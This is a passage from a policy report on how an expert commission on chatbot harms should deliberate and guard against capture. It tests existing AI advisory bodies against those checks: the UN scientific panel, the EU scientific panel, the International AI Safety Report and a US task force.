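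Outside reviewers then check whether the text matches the evidence tables and the votes. The commission should publish the reviewers' comments with its replies. Reviewers should not be able to rewrite a finding, but if they uncover an error that could change one, members should estimate and vote again.

It is harder to decide how much of the deliberation the public should see. The 1986 members deliberated in public and regretted it, writing that "public exposure treats the tentative as final, and the question as a challenge". The 1970 commission met in private, which left its leaders unable to disprove the charge that they had steered the result. Open meetings make it harder to bully a colleague or ignore a study, but they also encourage members to perform for their supporters and discourage them from abandoning positions they have defended on camera.

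Since 1993, the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates has compromised by publishing full transcripts of its meetings about five years late. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that, even with this delay, members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Later research found that less experienced members came better prepared, with more facts and figures, but engaged less freely in the debate over policy.

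For the chatbot commission, five years would be too long, because the next report would already be out. A workable rule would be:

- Hearings and presentations of evidence are open and online.
- Members discuss their estimates in closed sessions, and staff record them.
- Votes, with names, and all 15 final estimates, without names, appear with the report.
- Transcripts appear a year after the report, in time for critics to use them before the next one.
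- Outside reviewers can read the transcripts at once, in confidence.

An American version would need an exemption from FACA's rule on open meetings.

### The cycle with fifteen members

Suppose the members have read the evidence on depression. Each answers the selection panel's question again, giving the probability that regular companionship with a chatbot adds at least one case a year per hundred users. These are invented estimates, in percent, with members in the same order in both columns:

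| View at selection | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 90, 85, 80, 75, 75 | 60, 80, 75, 70, 65 |
| Undecided | 65, 55, 50, 40, 35 | 55, 50, 45, 40, 35 |
| Doubted harm | 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 30, 30, 20, 15, 25 |
| Median of all 15 | 50 | 45 |
| Range of the middle nine | 20 to 75 | 30 to 65 |

The two largest changes come from correcting misreadings. The member who began at 90% had been counting any spell of low mood as depression, and the one who began at 5% had been picturing a few minutes' use a week. Everyone else moves by ten points or less.

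If the commission simply voted on whether harm was more likely than not, six members would vote yes, eight would vote no, and one, whose estimate was exactly 50%, would abstain. Newspapers would report that experts had found chatbots safe. Before the discussion, the same vote would have tied seven to seven, so a five-point shift by one undecided member would have produced that headline.

Members vote on the finding that their protocol allows, which on present evidence is "not known". It might pass by twelve votes to three, with the dissenters saying they would have marked the evidence down less for coming from adults. The report gives the finding, the vote, the dissent and all 15 members' probability estimates. The IPCC's phrase "about as likely as not" would fit the median of these estimates but hide their range of 15% to 80%.

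The ministry can use the members' estimates even though they disagree. In the earlier example, requiring chatbots to refer users in crisis to a helpline was worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeded 5%, and every member's estimate is above that. The members split eight to seven on whether the probability exceeds 40%, the engineer's threshold for a ban on under-16s.

The members at 80% and 15% could then design a trial together, large enough to detect one extra case per hundred. Before it starts, each would write down how either result would change their estimate. The member at 80% would move to 95% if the trial found harm and to 50% if it did not, while the member at 15% would move to 60% or 5%.

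Each member's two future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each result is, must average out to their present estimate. The believer must therefore think the probability that the trial finds harm is two in three, and the doubter must think it is about 18%. A member who said that a finding of harm would raise their estimate but a finding of no harm would leave it unchanged would contradict themselves, and a colleague could point that out before any money was spent.

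The two are now 65 points apart. The gap would shrink to 35 points if the trial finds harm and to 45 if it does not. Either result would close far more of the gap than the best question about AI catastrophe that Rosenberg and colleagues' participants could find.

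## Checking a commission for capture: the AI panels that exist now

Outsiders can't attend a commission's closed sessions, so they have to judge it by what it publishes. Capture by conviction doesn't leave a payment for a journalist to find, as capture by money may. Outsiders can still run four checks drawn from existing research, though using them to look for capture in a commission is this report's suggestion.

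### Four checks

One way to check a commission for capture is to ask whether someone who knew only what a member had said before joining could have predicted the member's vote. Researchers similarly predict judges' votes from the appointing president's party.

The reversal test checks whether any results would have permitted the opposite of each finding under the commission's published rules. It applies to a whole panel the instruction to imagine the opposite result, which Charles Lord and colleagues used to remove biased reading in individuals. The chatbot commission's table of findings on loneliness passes because its rows include findings in both directions. The 1986 pornography commission fails on ordinary pornography because its members declined to clear any category unless every instance was harmless.

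One check is to give the same evidence to a second panel with different members and see whether it reaches the same finding. The studies that gave one dataset to many teams support this check, and the Surgeon General's 1986 workshop was a rough version of it. But agreement means little if both panels come from the same pool. If 70% of the experts in a field share a view, two randomly drawn panels of 15 would have matching majorities about 90% of the time before anyone read a study.

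One check for capture is whether the commission's predictions come true. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. In the trial that two members of the chatbot commission designed together, the believer put the probability of a finding of harm at two in three, and the doubter put it at 18%. If the trial finds harm, the believer scores 0.11 and the doubter 0.67. If it does not, they score 0.44 and 0.03. One trial can't show who is the better judge, so members would need to make dozens of smaller forecasts that come due between reports.

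### Thirteen votes out of fifteen

Suppose a journalist reads everything the 15 members of the chatbot commission wrote before joining, predicts how each will vote on whether chatbots raise rates of depression, and gets 13 right.

If earlier statements had no connection with votes, each prediction would be like a coin toss. Of the 32,768 ways that fifteen tosses can fall, 105 give exactly 13 correct predictions, 15 give 14, and one gives all 15. That makes 121 ways, or about 0.4%, so chance is a poor explanation. (Members influence one another, which makes the true figure less certain.)

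This result still doesn't prove capture, because the members may have been right all along. Geologists would also vote predictably on whether the continents move. If chatbots do cause depression, members who had worked this out from earlier research would vote as predicted even after reading the new evidence fairly.

Weak evidence produces the same pattern even if nobody was right at the start. Someone firmly convinced that AI causes a particular harm will still vote that it does after reading one modest study to the contrary. If honest members with thin evidence each have an 85% chance of voting as they would have before, 13 or more of the 15 predictions will be correct about 60% of the time. An honest commission would therefore usually produce this result, even though it looks suspicious when compared with a coin toss.

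The two wrong predictions may be more informative than the 13 right ones. If 13 members expected harm, two doubted it, and all 15 voted to find harm, the evidence persuaded both doubters. If seven expected harm, eight doubted it, and one from each side switched, the evidence persuaded almost nobody.

Outsiders can test a standing commission better because they can repeat the check after the evidence changes. Suppose a large trial produces a result that is 20 times as likely if chatbots are harmless as if they cause depression. An honest member who was 90% confident of harm before the trial should now be about 31% confident. If the members who believed in harm all vote for it again, they should have to explain what was wrong with the trial and whether they objected to its design before seeing the result.

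### How the UN chose its panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest existing body to a standing commission on AI harms. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to report annually on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Its members assess existing research and do not set rules or prescribe policy.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, chosen for their expertise, with attention to discipline, region, gender and governments' nominations. Nineteen are women, and no country has more than two members. These criteria do not include balance between people who expect AI to do great harm and people who doubt it.

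The General Assembly appointed all 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the United States, which voted against along with Paraguay, objected to the panel itself as UN overreach. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to state institutions and a role in managing a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other 39. The vote therefore shows wide support for having a panel, but it did not check individual members, whose selection was in effect decided when the Secretary-General chose the 40 names.

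All 40 terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Because the terms are not staggered, the whole panel could change at once, and a new Secretary-General could recommend every successor. The positions are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members depend on other employers while doing work that has required two or three meetings a week.

Four members work for the large US technology firms Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page also lists a managing director at Russia's Sberbank, a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs a Chinese laboratory. Under the chatbot commission's disclosure form, the four employees could advise but not vote. They know how companies build and test these systems, and they can't outvote the other 36 members.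 But on a panel that works by consensus, every member has a chance to soften a sentence, and the public can't tell which sentences changed.

### Rules left to the members

Governments disagreed about how the panel should work and left it to write its own rules of procedure, as Oweke explains. At the UN's panels on climate and biodiversity, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Setting its own rules protects the AI panel from governments, but it also meant that members had to invent their procedures while writing their first report. They first met on 3 March, and the report appeared on 1 July.

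Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, proposed a different design in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). It included notes of dissenting opinions and an advisory council that could amend the report by a two-thirds vote. Dissent notes would have helped readers. Governments were probably right not to adopt the amendment power, because it would have let a body designed to win political support rewrite findings.

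Public knowledge of the panel's methods comes largely from a June briefing to the General Assembly by its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), members ranked the seven working groups by where they could contribute most, and could attend any group's meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. No member could veto what the majority wanted. Before publication, each member could sign off on the report or record a disagreement at the end, and no one recorded one.

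The sign-off rule is good and resembles the dissents proposed for the chatbot commission, but members could use it only after months of negotiation had already smoothed over differences in the text. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, some members had stronger concerns than the text states, and readers can't tell how many members or which concerns.

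Money and staff are the other weak points. In its resolution, the General Assembly asked for staff support "within existing resources". When a reporter pointed out that the UN was running out of money, Guterres replied that he was sure he could find funds for a purpose of global interest, according to a UN transcript. Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund then contributed. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. Even if no donor ever asks for anything, a co-chair who has to raise money from the governments that read the report is in an awkward position.

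According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's technology office to run the secretariat alone, because UN agencies compete for roles in AI policy. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies. Three drafting assistants from the United Nations University answer to the panel on the content of the report, which is a sensible protection. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, several of which have their own AI programmes.

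### The July 2026 report and its critics

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. It states that members are in "broad consensus" but do not necessarily endorse every point.

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the fullest critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that outsiders have no way to rule out capture, though they stress that they have no evidence of it.

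The critics' strongest point is about conflicts of interest. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but the UN has not published the declarations. The critics note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. The AI panel named its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Publishing all of this would take little effort, and it is more necessary than usual for this panel because so much AI research depends on industry.

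In a passage on open-source AI, the report describes Meta's Llama models as powerful and mentions Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat. The panel includes people who work for Meta, Google DeepMind and Sberbank, as well as the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Any fair account of open models would probably include most of these names, so the passage is not evidence of influence. But readers have no way to learn whether those members drafted it or took no part in writing it.

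Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel smoothed over disagreement, although its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. The objection is fair, though members did list questions on which they could not reach confident conclusions, including how AI affects jobs and the wider economy. Admitting that evidence is missing is useful, but it doesn't show readers where the 40 experts disagreed about the same evidence.

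Critics also object that panel members warn about developers testing their own systems, then rely on evidence from developers or people close to them. The critics' example is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. This example is weaker than the general point, because the estimate comes from METR, an independent evaluator, though METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models. The panel does cite company blog posts and technical reports, and often nobody else has the data. It could still have marked which claims rest on a company's word. The chatbot commission's protocol would do this by lowering the grade of any study that outsiders can't rerun.

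Finally, the critics say the panel never explained its priorities. They think its report gives too much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research agendas of prominent members. The report has whole sections on human rights, neglected languages and children, so the imbalance is smaller than the criticism implies. Bengio had told the Assembly that members chose the themes for their relevance to policy, which explains why they included those topics but not how they ranked them.

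In a related complaint, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and so hides who is accountable. As Salvaggio acknowledges, panel members attribute harm mainly to design and deployment decisions elsewhere in the report. The definition therefore did not determine that finding, but a government that copied only the definition into law would leave the finding out.

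Tucker and colleagues disclosed their own connections to the subject. One of the five had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published them has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors. Readers can weigh the argument with that in mind, and the critics ask only for the same disclosure from the panel.

### What has changed since

The co-chairs had answered some of these points in advance. Ressa said in June that members update their disclosures continually, that the panel limits who can see its documents, and that members raise concerns about undue influence with one another. These are real safeguards, but people outside the panel can't check whether they work.

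In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to someone who funded a company is weaker than a job there, and publishing the declarations of interest would let outsiders judge by how much.

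The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Members also plan shorter briefs, including one on child safety, and may set up a way to consult outside experts. The comprehensive report would be the natural place to publish a method, the declarations and any dissents.

### Running the checks on the UN panel

The panel published no votes, so the prediction check can only be run loosely, on themes. Three themes were easy to predict from members' known views and expertise. Ressa told the General Assembly in 2025 that the world faced an "information Armageddon", and the 2026 report has a heading on how AI can erode "the shared reality". Bengio has long warned of losing control of advanced AI, and that risk is prominent in the summary. Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights online, sits on the panel, and the main findings include children's rights.

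Capture would produce this pattern, but so would appointing people who know their subjects. The panel's reference list includes work by at least six of its own members, which is also normal for leading experts. The World Health Organization's cancer agency does better by assigning studies to reviewers who have no connection to them.

The panel's mandate does well on the reversal check because it names opportunities as well as risks, so a reassuring report was possible. But the panel does badly on rules, because members published none linking results to findings. For example, it is hard to think of evidence that would have changed their statement that AI companions "offer meaningful benefits but create significant risks", because almost any set of studies would be consistent with it.

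Members also wrote that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact does. This may be true of a single conversation, but the 21-day trial of an AI companion found no overall effect, and people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Two of the four works cited for the claim are also cited for the risks of companions, and the reference list numbers some works twice. With a protocol that defined what counts as one study and how to grade it, members would have caught this. Under the chatbot commission's rules, they would have rated the claim "not known".

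The panel also doesn't clearly separate findings from recommendations. Bengio assured governments that it makes no recommendations, yet members wrote that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for continuing talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That is a recommendation, perhaps a good one, and it favours the UN, which hosts the panel and supplies its staff.

Members made few forecasts that can be checked. They wrote that if recent progress continued, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so the "days" part of the forecast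 came true within five months. This is evidence that members read the trend correctly, but it doesn't test their judgement of harm, for which they gave no dates or probabilities.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) is the obvious second source to compare with the UN panel, but agreement between the two should count as less than two independent opinions. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel cites the report for one of its main messages, the "evidence dilemma" that policymakers must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late.

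### The International AI Safety Report

The safety report grew out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its mandate is narrower than the UN panel's. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks, and describes their capabilities, their risks and how developers and governments can manage those risks. It makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contribute, more than 30 countries and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

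Because the report is about safety, it concentrates on what could go wrong. That is legitimate, just as a report on road accidents need not list the benefits of driving, but it means the report isn't an overall verdict on AI. It reviews published research and describes gaps in the evidence, but doesn't grade each finding under a scheme like GRADE. As with the UN panel, an outsider can follow the citations but can't work out what result would have reversed a conclusion.

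### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, creates a scientific panel with a different job, which is to help officials enforce the law. A European Commission (2025) regulation requires its experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so none of the UN panel's four employees of US technology firms could serve on it. The Act also requires each expert to declare their interests publicly, as critics want the UN to require.

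The Commission selects the experts for their scientific or technical expertise, independence and objectivity, and must ensure fair representation by gender and geography. It planned for up to 60 members with renewable two-year terms. These rules deal well with capture by industry but do less about appointment capture, because the Commission both chooses the experts and enforces the law they advise on, and members who want a second term have a reason to please it. As at the UN, no rule requires a balance of opinions among members.

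The panel's work includes advising on which models pose "systemic" risk and therefore face stricter duties. The European Commission's (2025) call for members also lists helping to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating models. Experts would do best to settle those methods before they test any company's model, for the same reason that the chatbot commission registers its protocol first.

The panel's most unusual power is the "qualified alert". If its experts suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or meets the conditions for systemic risk, they can formally notify the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then demand information from the company or evaluate the model. An alert therefore has more force than a published finding, though the Commission decides whether to act.

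Alerts would also make the forecast check easier, because each one is a specific claim about a named model that later evidence can support or undermine. Outsiders could count how many alerts proved justified and how many serious incidents involved models for which the panel had issued no alert. They would need both counts, because a panel that rarely issued alerts could look excellent on the first alone.

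### The US task force

On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Unlike the three expert bodies, it is led by a member of the administration whose policy it would inform. A president is entitled to such a group, but its conclusions should not carry the authority of an independent panel.

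The Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts groups made up wholly of federal employees, so its rules on balance and open meetings will not apply to the task force if all its members are officials. They may apply if outside experts or company executives join as members. To make any of the four checks, outsiders need a published charter, a list of members and their interests, and unclassified reasons for the task force's findings.

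### The panels compared

The table compares the three expert bodies with the design proposed for the chatbot commission. It leaves out the task force, which is part of the government it advises. Each of the three bodies has a strength the others lack, but none selects members to balance opinions on how dangerous AI is.

| Design choice | UN panel | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | Proposed chatbot commission |
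|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Which models pose systemic risk, and how to evaluate them | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and how to manage them | Effect of regular chatbot companionship on named outcomes in under-18s |
| Output | Annual report and shorter briefs; no recommendations | Advice to enforcers; qualified alerts | Recurring report; no recommendations | Report every three years; findings only |
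| Who chooses members | Secretary-General recommends; General Assembly votes on the whole list | European Commission | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel | Three authorities, each choosing from names drawn by lot |
| Terms | Three years, all ending together | Two years, renewable | Contributors join for an edition | Six years, staggered, not renewable |
| Balance | Expertise, region, gender | Expertise, region, gender | Country | Skill and opinion |
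| Interests | Members disclose them, but the UN has not published them; four work for large US technology firms | Independent of AI providers; public declarations | Separate advisory and writing roles | Published forms; no votes for people with current industry pay |
| Rules of evidence | No published grading rules | Panel helps develop evaluation methods | Review of published research, without formal grades | Protocol registered before the search |
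| Secretariat | UN technology office, with other agencies | European Commission | UK AI Security Institute | Statistics office or academy of sciences |
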